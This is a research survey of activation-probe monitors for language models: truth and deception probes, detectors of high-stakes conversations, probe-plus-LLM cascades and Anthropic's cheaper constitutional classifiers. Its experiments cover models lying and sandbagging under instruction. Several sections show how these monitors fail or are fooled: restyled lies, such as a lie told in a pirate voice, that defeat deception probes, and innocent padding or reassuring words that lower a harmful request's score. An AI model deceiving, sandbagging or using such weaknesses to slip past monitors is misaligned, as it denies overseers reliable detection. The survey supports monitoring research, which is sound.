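*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) made statements harder by increasing the number of steps needed to judge them, rather than by using larger numbers or smaller cities in questions of the same form. The simplest statements were single facts, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Harder ones added a negation, joined two facts with "and", or required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". Separate arithmetic statements had one to three operations.

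Probes trained on single facts were reliable mainly for statements that the model could judge by recalling facts. Their accuracy fell considerably when the model had to compute intermediate results. A lack of facts is unlikely to explain the drop, because every counting statement drew on the same kind of knowledge about cities. One counting task did behave like simple recall, but it listed only two cities, and the model had to judge whether exactly two were in a given country. The model could do this without counting by treating the statement as two facts joined by "and".

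Layer depth explains part of the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes could identify true statements of fact in early to middle layers, but true arithmetic and counting statements only in much later ones. A probe on an early layer may read the hidden state before the model has computed the answer.

At early layers (4 to 10), probes trained on single facts were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to zero. They ranked the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia" below false ones such as "The city of Paris is not in France". They had probably learned whether the city and the country belong together, which adding "not" doesn't change. Probes on the middle layers handled negation well. A near-perfect score on familiar statements was therefore not enough to identify a layer whose probes would generalise.

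Other simple changes of form are less damaging. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on single facts also worked on statements joined by "and" and, though less well on some topics, on statements joined by "or". Poulis and colleagues also found that telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct could improve transfer between recall tasks. Tillman and Mossing use a similar idea in their prompted probes.

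### A lie detector trained on one-line facts

A truth probe classifies statements as true or false, but a model can be wrong without lying. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive. They paired the same short factual statements with two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. They then trained a logistic regression to predict from the hidden states which instruction the model had received.

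The researchers supplied each statement themselves, so the same text followed both instructions. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true. For example, after "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet reached "largest" or "smallest".

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports AUROCs above 0.96 for the original probe on more realistic tests. In one, a model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately underperformed on a capability test (sandbagging). That is impressive transfer for a probe trained on one-line facts, but the probe also flagged entirely honest responses as deceptive.

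Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on Gemma-2-9B and got much less consistent results. The probe's average AUROC across ten test sets was 0.689. It scored 0.984 when the model had explicit instructions to deceive a user, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the far larger Llama-3.3-70B, which may explain the difference, though nobody has isolated the cause.

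The hidden states did contain enough information to separate the examples. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each test set and scored it on the rest, it reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Such probes could also exploit incidental patterns in the dataset, so these figures are an optimistic upper bound.

### Matching the probe to the lie

Natarajan and colleagues then tried to improve the training method by changing the instructions. They had a language model write honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment, white lies and lies told under pressure, along with many rewordings of the general instruction. They also varied the facts, the layer and the tokens, and trained 2,000 probes in all.

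The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, against 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, instructions accounted for 71.0%. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They tried many pairs of instructions but only three layers, so the layer could still matter in general.

The best single general-purpose probe, chosen on a small validation set, raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes separately for each test set raised it from 0.689 to 0.797. The improvement was uneven, as the table shows.

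| Test set | General probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving a user on explicit instructions | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

An operator could not expect the larger gain in practice, because the researchers used the test labels to choose each probe. One test set contained only 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses. With so few examples, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the best of 16 probes could look much better by luck.

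To check this, they chose a probe on one half of each test set and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. On new examples they generated for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 kinds but was among the best three for only eight. Knowing the kind of deception in advance helps, though less reliably than the gain of 0.108 suggests. Even the best probe for sandbagging has an AUROC of only 0.66, which is far too low for a monitor that must raise few false alarms.

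### Transfer from one kind of lie to another

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, measured transfer in both directions, using probes trained on three kinds of deception in four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. In the first kind, the model answered factual questions after being told to lie. In the second, it played a deceptive character in conversations, and in the third, it gave answers that contradicted its apparent beliefs. The table gives the AUROCs for two of the sizes.

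| Model and training data | Instructed lies | Deceptive role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, instructed lies | 0.998 | 0.512 | 0.215 |
| 4 billion, role-play | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.854 |
| 4 billion, contradicted beliefs | 0.327 | 0.488 | 1.000 |
| 27 billion, instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| 27 billion, role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| 27 billion, contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

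All the probes were nearly perfect on the kind of deception they were trained on, but most were near chance or below it on the other kinds. The probe trained on instructed lies in the largest model scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs, so it usually gave honest answers higher scores than deceptive ones. Reversing its sign would give 0.853, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new lies to know the sign was wrong.

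To check whether the probes had failed only because each dataset has a different best layer, Kumar retrained them at the best layer for the target dataset. He found no improvement on average. However, the baseline average in this test is 0.602 for the largest model, while the six transfer scores in the table average 0.418. These two averages should match, so the test is weak evidence about whether the choice of layer matters.

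*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, on Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four. Neither these probes nor earlier ones detected sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Transfer to sycophancy was better in base models than in chat models, so chat training may change how a model encodes these lies.

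A wider mix of training data helps. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (*The Geometry of Lies*, 2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.3-70B on several deception datasets at once and tested it on datasets left out of training. Its score averaged about 0.92, excluding one especially difficult dataset. The probe did no better than a method that used no labelled lies and instead took the difference between the model's average hidden state when playing deceptive characters and its average when playing honest ones.

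### The same lie told by a pirate

Kumar also kept the kind of lie fixed and changed only its style. He asked the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a small child and a robot, and applied the probes trained on ordinary instructed lies. The average AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.485 on the largest model, which is no better than guessing, and to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model.

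He then trained new probes on ordinary answers plus four of the styles. The new probe for the largest model averaged 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that the original probes failed because their training data was too narrow, and that they failed more on larger models because those models follow style instructions more closely.

However, his control shows that most of the recovery on the largest model came from changing the layer. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and a probe trained only on ordinary answers averaged 0.921 on the same four styles at layer 34, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. More varied training data added a further 0.06.

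Both layers scored perfectly or almost perfectly on ordinary answers, so an operator could not have told from these scores that one layer was fragile. Poulis and colleagues' probes had the same problem with negation. The result is also a reason not to apply Natarajan and colleagues' figure of 2.7% for the layer to unfamiliar inputs. Adding a few restyled examples to the validation data would be an easy way to choose between layers that otherwise look equally good.

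### When a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence

Some lies cannot be identified from the reply alone. In one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. The reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues excluded this dataset from the average of 0.92 above.

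The benchmark's own probe, trained on pairs of instructions, scored 0.12 on this dataset for Llama-3.3-70B. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer ranked the lies well, but detected none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

High AUROCs on this dataset can also mislead. Of the 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so flagging every denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that consisted of exactly the same sentence, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. On Llama, their directions based on deceptive and honest characters then scored within the range of randomly chosen directions, so they had been detecting the wording of a denial.

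Al Zami and colleagues therefore tried to detect knowledge instead of deception. They collected 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about unrecorded private details of real places. They inserted the same denial after every question, so the wording of the replies could not affect the result. Then they took the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups.

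This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. Differences in the questions may have contributed, since a text classifier could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. The result still matters for monitoring, because an LLM monitor that reads only the transcript has no access to the information stored in the other model. On Liars' Bench, such a monitor was the best detector overall but failed on this dataset.

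Detectors still miss many lies of every kind in the benchmark when thresholds are strict. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

### Fiction, role-play and failed lies

Some apparent errors arise because people can disagree about what counts as deception. Natarajan and colleagues' general probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, though few people would call an author a liar because a character says something false. Under the definition in Liars' Bench, a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition works well for direct answers, but when a model has been told to play a character, it is less clear whether the model is asserting what the character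 says.

In another example, the prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing, told it to protect the company's reputation even by omitting information, and asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the general probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions to tell outright lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may respond to whether the role calls for a lie, regardless of what the model then does. This could also explain the AUROC of 0.374 on the test of lying under pressure, where the model sometimes told the truth.

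Kumar's data supports this explanation. In 29% to 41% of the cases where he told a model to lie, its response still contained the correct answer. He kept these responses as examples of deception. On the two models he checked, the probes separated them from honest answers as well as they separated successful lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. The true share of failed lies may be higher, because he searched only for the exact wording of the correct answer. For example, one response correctly placed the musical *South Pacific* in World War II but counted as a successful lie because the expected answer was "WWII".

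These probes seem to detect when a model is acting under an instruction to deceive. Natarajan and colleagues call this intent, but a probe could perform equally well by detecting the instruction itself, which would be absent when a model deceives on its own initiative. Kumar tried to build a sandbagging dataset from examples that a model answered correctly when told to be honest and incorrectly when told to underperform, but found at most one such example per model.

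The Boeing answer is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to detect false statements. But Kumar labeled his training data according to the instruction, and under that rule the same truthful answer could count as deceptive, which would make the alarm correct. A false positive rate is meaningful only after the operator has chosen between these two definitions of what the monitor should detect.

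## Detecting high-stakes conversations with a probe and a language model together

People can disagree as much about whether a conversation is high-stakes as about whether an answer is deceptive. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) call a conversation high-stakes if the language model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences, such as when a user asks for medical or investment advice. They trained probes to detect these conversations and compared them with LLM monitors. They then combined the two in a cascade, where a probe scores every conversation and an LLM monitor classifies only those with uncertain scores.

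### Training data from GPT-4o

When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on telltale words, so they split the task into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, for a given subject, type of user and kind of consequence. In one pair about the environment, the high-stakes situation is a chemical plant discharging untreated waste into the sea near a small town, and the low-stakes one is pupils losing interest in a school composting project.

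GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation, following instructions about tone, length, language and style. In this pair, both messages are anxious questions in English. Because tone and language vary in the same way in both classes, a probe cannot use them to tell the classes apart.

Next, GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. The researchers dropped every message with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also trained a word-count classifier and removed messages containing its most predictive words. This left about 8,000 messages, roughly 60% in English and the rest in Hindi, German and French.

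A word-count classifier could still predict the stakes from vocabulary with 88.9% accuracy on the training data. The strongest signs of high stakes included "crisis" and "emergency", and those of low stakes included "minor" and "whiskers".

### Six ways of pooling

The probes used hidden states from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, which the researchers chose by cross-validation on the synthetic data. Each probe gives every token a score and then combines the scores in one of six ways:

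- the mean over all tokens
- the maximum
- the score of the last token
- the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens
- a "softmax" average, which gives more weight to tokens with higher scores
- the learned weighting of an attention probe

The softmax average weights each token in proportion to exp(s/5), where s is its score. For three tokens with scores of 0, 0 and 6, the mean is 2, the maximum is 6 and the softmax average is about 3.7. A single high-scoring token therefore raises the result more than it would in a plain mean, but less than it would if only the maximum counted.

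The attention, softmax and mean probes worked best, and the last-token probe consistently did poorly. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Probes that take a maximum came close to the others only on conversations between doctors and patients, where particular words may determine whether the stakes are high. The researchers used the attention probe for the later experiments because it had the highest average AUROC on their development data, although the softmax probe did slightly better on the test data.

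### Six test sets without the middling cases

The test data came from six existing datasets, not from the process that produced the training data. The researchers had GPT-4o label the examples and balanced each set so that half were high-stakes. They used separate samples from four of the datasets during development and kept the other two, Mental Health and Aya Redteaming, only for testing.

| Test set | Contents | Examples | Average length in tokens | Two people agree | Person and GPT-4o agree |
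|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | chatbot conversations, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 | 80% | 89% |
| ToolACE | synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | 804 | 79% | 87% |
| MT Samples | medical reports | 604 | 785 | 85% | 93% |
| MTS Dialog | conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 | 78% | 84% |
| Mental Health | social media posts | 540 | 170 | 85% | 92% |
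| Aya Redteaming | prompts meant to elicit harmful replies | 1,513 | 23 | 58% | 75% |

The researchers filtered the test sets in the same way as the training data, removing examples with a stakes score of 4 to 7 or low confidence. However, the paper gives the confidence cut-off for the test sets as 8 in one place and 6 in another. The experiment therefore leaves out many of the inputs that are hard because their label is debatable. It provides little evidence about how a probe would score conversations of middling stakes, which a real service cannot remove from its traffic.

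These middling conversations could greatly increase the number of alarms. Suppose their average score is halfway between those of clear low-stakes and clear high-stakes conversations. In the Gaussian model, with an AUROC of 0.916, a threshold that flags 1% of clear low-stakes conversations would flag about 9% of middling ones. If a third of the traffic were middling and high-stakes conversations were rare, middling conversations would cause about four fifths of all alarms. Whether those alarms were false would depend on which conversations the operator counted as high-stakes.

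The comparison between monitors is still valid after filtering, because they were all tested on the same examples. If anything, the filtering may favour the LLM monitors, since the remaining examples were clear to another language model. But every monitor's accuracy is probably higher than it would be on unfiltered traffic.

Some disagreement remained after filtering. The paper's main contributors scored samples from each test set by hand, with two people scoring each example. After the scores were converted to "high" or "low", two people agreed 78% of the time, and a person agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time. The samples were small, and the margin of error for agreement between people on Aya Redteaming is 21 percentage points.

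People agreed more with GPT-4o than with one another, as we would expect if GPT-4o's labels were close to the consensus and each person departed from it independently 13% of the time. Two people would then agree when both followed the consensus or both departed from it, which happens with probability 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%. A monitor that reproduced GPT-4o's labels perfectly would still disagree with a given person on about one conversation in eight.

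### Accuracy against LLM monitors

McKenzie and colleagues built two kinds of LLM monitor, using models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For the prompted monitors, they asked a model to classify the conversation and compared the probabilities it assigned to each of the two answers. This avoids refusals, which were common because many of the conversations are about harmful subjects. They tried four prompts and chose one for each model using the development data. For the fine-tuned monitors, they attached a classifier to a model of up to 12 billion parameters and trained the whole model on the synthetic messages.

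The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. It performed about as well as LLM monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Prompted Llama-3.3-70B did better, with a mean AUROC of 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another. Probes on smaller models did nearly as well as the main probe, at 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B.

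The gap widened at a strict threshold of 1% FPR, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best LLM monitor caught 55%. Neither result is good enough for a system that blocks users automatically. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first-stage filter could tolerate an FPR of 20% to 40%, because a false alarm at that stage only uses some extra computation. The probe catches far more high-stakes conversations at those rates.

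The probe also far outperformed a word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic data, which suggests it had learned more than a list of alarming words. Gao found a much smaller difference in AUROC when he reused the benchmark. A word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.940 and a probe had 0.945, both not far below the 0.957 of his combined monitor. His test examples appear to be the MT Samples medical reports, since his error rates correspond to 302 examples per class and he groups the data by medical specialty.

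At the stricter of Gao's two thresholds, however, the word-based classifier caught only 38% of high-stakes reports and the probe 50%, while the combination caught 64%. Gao had only 69 negative examples to certify the 5% limit on false alarms, so he had to set the threshold very cautiously, and all three monitors raised false alarms on 1% or less of the negative test examples. The 64% is therefore a better result than the 5% target suggests. The combination's higher catch rate also indicates that the words and the hidden states supplied partly different information.

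### What the probe costs

For each token, the attention probe multiplies a hidden state of 8,192 numbers by two vectors. McKenzie and colleagues count this as 16,384 operations. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 billion operations to process a token, or roughly a million times as many. For a 500-token conversation, the probe needs about 8 million operations, Llama-3.1-8B about 8 trillion and Llama-3.3-70B about 70 trillion. (Counting the probe's additions as well as its multiplications would double its figure, which hardly matters at this scale.)

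These savings depend on already having the hidden states. The researchers assume that Llama-3.3-70B is the model answering the user, so the probe can reuse its hidden states. If an operator had to run Llama-3.3-70B only to obtain them, processing the conversation up to layer 31 would take about 27 trillion operations, more than three times as many as using Llama-3.1-8B as the monitor.

### A few labelled examples from the target data

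A small amount of realistic training data improved the probes. In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, better than prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

Probes trained on both the synthetic messages and the target examples did better than probes trained on the target examples alone, even with 256 target examples. But the researchers did not give the fine-tuned LLM monitors the same target examples, so it is unclear whether the probes would have kept their lead if both had received them. The experiment also covers only the four datasets with development samples, and those samples had gone through the same filter. The gain from target examples therefore comes from matching the source and style of the test data, and the experiment does not show whether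 extra labels help with middling cases.

### Where the probe did worse

The averages don't show that the probes failed in different ways. On ToolACE, the probes missed many high-stakes conversations because the stakes depended on how someone would use the system. For example, looking up a share price is routine, but the stakes are higher when an AI agent supplies prices to a company that trades on them.

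On the Mental Health dataset, the probes did worse than nearly every LLM monitor. They often flagged very short posts with little context, such as "What's the schedule?", and longer posts that combined a description of depression with coping advice or polite thanks. McKenzie and colleagues do not know why the probes did worse than the other monitors.

The researchers report that performance falls on conceptually ambiguous datasets, where annotators agree less. Aya Redteaming had the lowest agreement, and the probe's AUROC on it was 0.90, compared with 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF. Some Aya Redteaming prompts depend on cultural knowledge, such as a request for a funny story about sati, the historical practice in which a widow burned on her husband's funeral pyre.

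However, the pattern is weak. Annotators agreed well on Mental Health, where the probes performed poorly. On Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every LLM monitor except prompted Llama-3.3-70B. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judgements about these prompts vary between language models, and note that the probes and the best LLM monitor both relied on Llama-3.3-70B. With only six datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of disputed labels from the effects of length, subject and missing context.

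At strict thresholds, the probes had low recall on every test set except MT Samples. The estimate for MTS Dialog is especially uncertain because that set has only 43 low-stakes examples.

A partial replication gave worse results. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 3,000 of the synthetic messages, using hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out synthetic messages, but no probe exceeded 0.774 on Anthropic HH-RLHF. As in the original work, probes that used every token did better than those that used only the last token, which scored about 0.69.

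Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap mainly to their smaller model. That may explain part of it, but McKenzie and colleagues' own probe on Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.03 on average. The replication also used fewer training messages and a compressed version of the model, and it chose the layer differently. Its results suggest that the strong transfer from synthetic to real conversations depends on details of the set-up.

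### Words that mislead the probe

McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand. In one, a user had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit doors and asked whether this was "extremely wrong". The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but as low-stakes when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

Similarly, reassuring words can cause the probe to miss real danger. It missed prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering", and phrases such as "minor wound", and sometimes jokes, could lower the score even when the situation was serious. In another test, the user asked for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then asked for instructions for harassing people in the street, and the harmless first request lowered the score.

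The attention probe learns each token's weight separately from its score, which helps explain these errors. In a message about a signal jammer, "jammer" suggested high stakes, but the probe gave most weight to "research" and "purposes", which suggested low stakes, so the whole message received a low score. Because the probe averages token scores using learned weights, a user can lower the score of an alarming request by adding enough innocent text.

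The filters did not remove such errors. GPT-4o would probably rate the emergency-exit message as clearly low-stakes, so the message would stay in the test set. The test set therefore includes some inputs with misleading wording, but very few whose label GPT-4o rated as doubtful.

### Sending uncertain conversations to an LLM monitor

The cascade works as follows:

1. The probe scores every conversation.
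2. The system ranks the conversations by score and selects the k% closest to the median rank. With k = 40, these are the conversations between the 30th and 70th percentiles.
3. An LLM monitor scores the selected conversations.
4. Each selected conversation receives the average of its two scores, and the others keep the probe's score.

McKenzie and colleagues measured uncertainty by how close a probe's score was to the median score rather than to 0.5, because the probes tended to underestimate the stakes. A conversation with an estimated probability of 0.5 was usually more likely than not to be high-stakes. An operator can estimate the median from recent scores without labels. The researchers also tried sending the LLM monitor the conversations with the highest or lowest probe scores, and tried taking the larger of the two scores or keeping only the LLM monitor's. Selecting conversations near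 the median and averaging the two scores gave the most consistent results.

Combining the probe with a language model worked well when the language model was of moderate size. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gave the same mean AUROC as sending all of them. When the language model was better than the probe, the combination typically matched the language model's accuracy with a third to a half of the compute.

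With most LLM monitors, the best cascade performed better than either the probe or the LLM alone. Adding a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B helped even though it was less accurate than the probe. No cascade performed better than using prompted Llama-3.3-70B on every conversation, but a cascade could come close with much less computation.

### Ten conversations

An invented example shows which mistakes the cascade can correct. Suppose five of ten conversations are high-stakes, and the system flags any conversation with a final score above 0.5. With k = 40, the system sends D, E, F and G to the LLM monitor.

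| Conversation | True stakes | Probe score | LLM score | Final score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high | 0.95 | – | 0.95 | right | right |
| B | low | 0.90 | – | 0.90 | wrong | wrong |
| C | high | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | right | right |
| D | high | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.76 | right | right |
| E | low | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.31 | wrong | right |
| F | high | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.68 | wrong | right |
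| G | low | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.23 | right | right |
| H | low | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | right | right |
| I | high | 0.12 | – | 0.12 | wrong | wrong |
| J | low | 0.05 | – | 0.05 | right | right |

The LLM monitor corrects E and F, so accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. Messages B and I are still misclassified. Message B could be the one about the emergency exit, and message I could be the one about responsible money laundering. Their wording led the probe to give confident scores, so the system never sent them to the LLM monitor.

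AUROC rises only from 0.68 to 0.72. Of the 25 possible pairs of one high-stakes and one low-stakes conversation, the probe ranks 17 correctly and the cascade ranks 18 correctly. All seven of the cascade's errors involve conversation B or I.

The system would send B and I to the LLM monitor only if the operator raised k to 80. Even then, averaging the probe and LLM scores might only just correct them. If the LLM monitor scored B at 0.05 and I at 0.95, their final scores would be 0.475 and 0.535. Using the LLM score alone would correct them by a wider margin, but it would also discard the probe's information in cases where the LLM monitor was wrong.

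### Why a weaker second monitor can help

A less accurate monitor can improve the average if it makes different mistakes. The Gaussian model shows when this happens. Suppose the probe's class averages are d₁ standard deviations apart and the LLM monitor's are d₂ apart. If both scores have the same spread and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the separation for the average of the two scores is

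d = (d₁ + d₂)/√(2(1 + ρ))

A probe with an AUROC of 0.916 has d₁ = 1.95. If its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with those of a weaker monitor with d₂ = 1.5 (an AUROC of 0.86), averaging the two monitors' scores gives d = 2.14 and an AUROC of about 0.935, higher than either monitor alone. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the AUROC of the average would fall between those of the two monitors.

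The formula also shows when the second monitor is too weak. Averaging beats the probe only if

d₂/d₁ > √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1

With uncorrelated errors, the right-hand side is about 0.41, and it rises as the errors become more similar. Prompted Gemma-3-1B had a mean AUROC of 0.713, which corresponds to d₂ = 0.79 and a ratio of about 0.41. Even with independent errors, combining it with the probe could barely match the probe alone, and in the experiment the combination did much worse. The comparison with the experiment is only rough, because the two monitors' scores may not have had the same spread.

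The gains from combining the probe with most of the other monitors are good evidence that those monitors made partly different mistakes from the probe. This is plausible because the researchers trained the probe on synthetic messages and one layer of hidden states, while a prompted monitor uses the language model's general abilities to assess the whole text.

### When uncertainty is a poor guide

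An uncertain score is only an indirect reason to send a conversation to a second monitor. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for a cascade in which the second classifier's answer replaces the first's. An input should go to the second classifier when

P(second is right) − P(first is right) > c

where c is the cost of using the second classifier, expressed in units of accuracy. If the second classifier is equally reliable on every input, this rule is the same as sending those on which the first is least likely to be right.

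The rules differ when the second classifier's reliability varies between conversations. Suppose the probe has a 55% chance of being right about one conversation and the LLM monitor has a 58% chance, while for another conversation the chances are 70% and 95%. Routing by uncertainty would send the first conversation to the LLM monitor, for a gain of 3 percentage points, rather than the second, where the gain would be 25.

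Jitkrittum and colleagues identify noisy labels as one case where routing by uncertainty fails. The first classifier is uncertain about inputs with noisy labels, but the second cannot predict those labels any better, so sending it the inputs wastes computation. McKenzie and colleagues removed many of the conversations most likely to cause this problem. In their experiment, an uncertain probe score usually meant that the probe had trouble classifying a conversation that GPT-4o had rated clear. Such conversations are ideal for a second-stage language model. On unfiltered traffic, more of the conversations sent to the second stage would be disputable, and the cascade might gain less from the same computation.

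Distribution shift can also make the first classifier confident and wrong. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) proposes training a small additional model to predict when the first classifier will be wrong and the second right. In the example of ten conversations, this model would ideally pick B, E, F and I. It could catch confident mistakes only if they shared a recognisable feature, such as an alarming word in an otherwise mundane message.

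### Why the median needs changing when positives are rare

The median score is a sensible centre for the uncertain region only because McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets. When half the conversations are high-stakes, the median lies roughly where the two classes meet. If only one in a thousand is high-stakes, the median is the score of a typical low-stakes conversation.

We can use the Gaussian model to estimate the size of this effect for a probe with an AUROC of 0.916 and an operator who can send 10% of conversations to the LLM monitor. On balanced data, the 10% of conversations with probe scores around the median include 10% of the high-stakes ones, and these are among the hardest for the probe to classify. If only one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, the same selection includes just 1.5% of the high-stakes ones, and almost all the conversations the LLM monitor checks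 are harmless ones that scored far below the alarm threshold.

McKenzie and colleagues advise against routing around the median in a deployed system. An operator could instead centre the uncertain region on the score at which the system raises an alarm, or send only the highest-scoring conversations to the second stage, as Anthropic does. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, the highest-scoring tenth would include about 75% of the high-stakes conversations. But this would still miss harmful requests with very low scores, such as the one about responsible money laundering.

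## Anthropic's two-stage screening of conversations

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, sends a conversation to its second stage only when the probe's score is high. The company began with Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, which were accurate but expensive. These are separate language models that screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples that other models write using a "constitution", a written set of rules on what is allowed. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet.

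In the 2025 Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for monitors that use less compute by reusing the main model's hidden states. They trained these monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which asked for information about building biological weapons. The monitors classified only the user's prompt, not the model's answer. Prompts make up most of the text that a service processes, so reducing computation there matters most.

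Some of the roughly 6,500 harmful test prompts were rewritten in ways that did not occur in the training data. The harmless ones included prompts from OR-Bench, many of which sound harmful, so false positive rates were probably higher than on ordinary traffic. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve on the logarithmic scale described earlier.

### Why averaging hides a short harmful passage

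The simplest monitor was a mean probe, which averages the hidden states of all tokens and scores the result. Because the probe is linear, this is the same as scoring every token and averaging the scores. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a 20-token harmful question, and tokens score 4 inside the question and −4 elsewhere. The average is −3.84, compared with −4 for a harmless prompt. Ordinary variation between prompts could easily hide such a small difference.

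The moving-average probe is trained in the same way but applied differently. It converts each token's score into a number between 0 and 1 and keeps a running average:

s_t = σ(w·h_t)

EMA_t = 0.5 × s_t + 0.5 × EMA_(t−1)

The prompt's final score is the highest value that the exponential moving average (EMA) reaches. In the example, s is 0.98 for harmful tokens and 0.02 for harmless ones. The first harmful token raises the average to 0.50, the second to 0.74 and the fifth to 0.95. The 980 harmless tokens cannot then lower the final score.

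A single stray token scoring 0.98 can raise the moving average only to about 0.5, whereas taking the maximum would give the whole text a score of 0.98. But the last four tokens carry 94% of the weight, so the moving average offers little protection against an alarming phrase of several words. False alarms are also more likely in long texts. If each separate stretch of text had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a text with 1,000 such stretches would have a chance of nearly 10%.

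The third monitor, a suffix probe, appends a question about whether the text contains harmful biological information and uses the hidden state of the last token. This resembles Tillman and Mossing's prompted probing. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the added question does not change the prompt's hidden states, and the main model only has to process the extra words.

### Probes against dedicated classifiers

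Cunningham and colleagues compared these probes with dedicated classifiers of four sizes, fine-tuned from smaller language models. They also copied the main model's final layer and retrained only that copy as a classifier. The table gives the compute each method uses as a percentage of the compute needed to run the main model. The figures for the mean probe, the moving-average probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps its models' details confidential.

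| Monitor | Added cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | below the 0.6% classifier |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about the same as the 25% classifier |

Changing only how the probe combined its token scores therefore raised its accuracy from below that of the smallest classifier to above that of one that used 2% of the main model's compute. The suffix probe was about as accurate, but its extra words made it use more compute than the 2% classifier. The dedicated classifiers might have done better with more training data, so the comparison may favor the probes somewhat.

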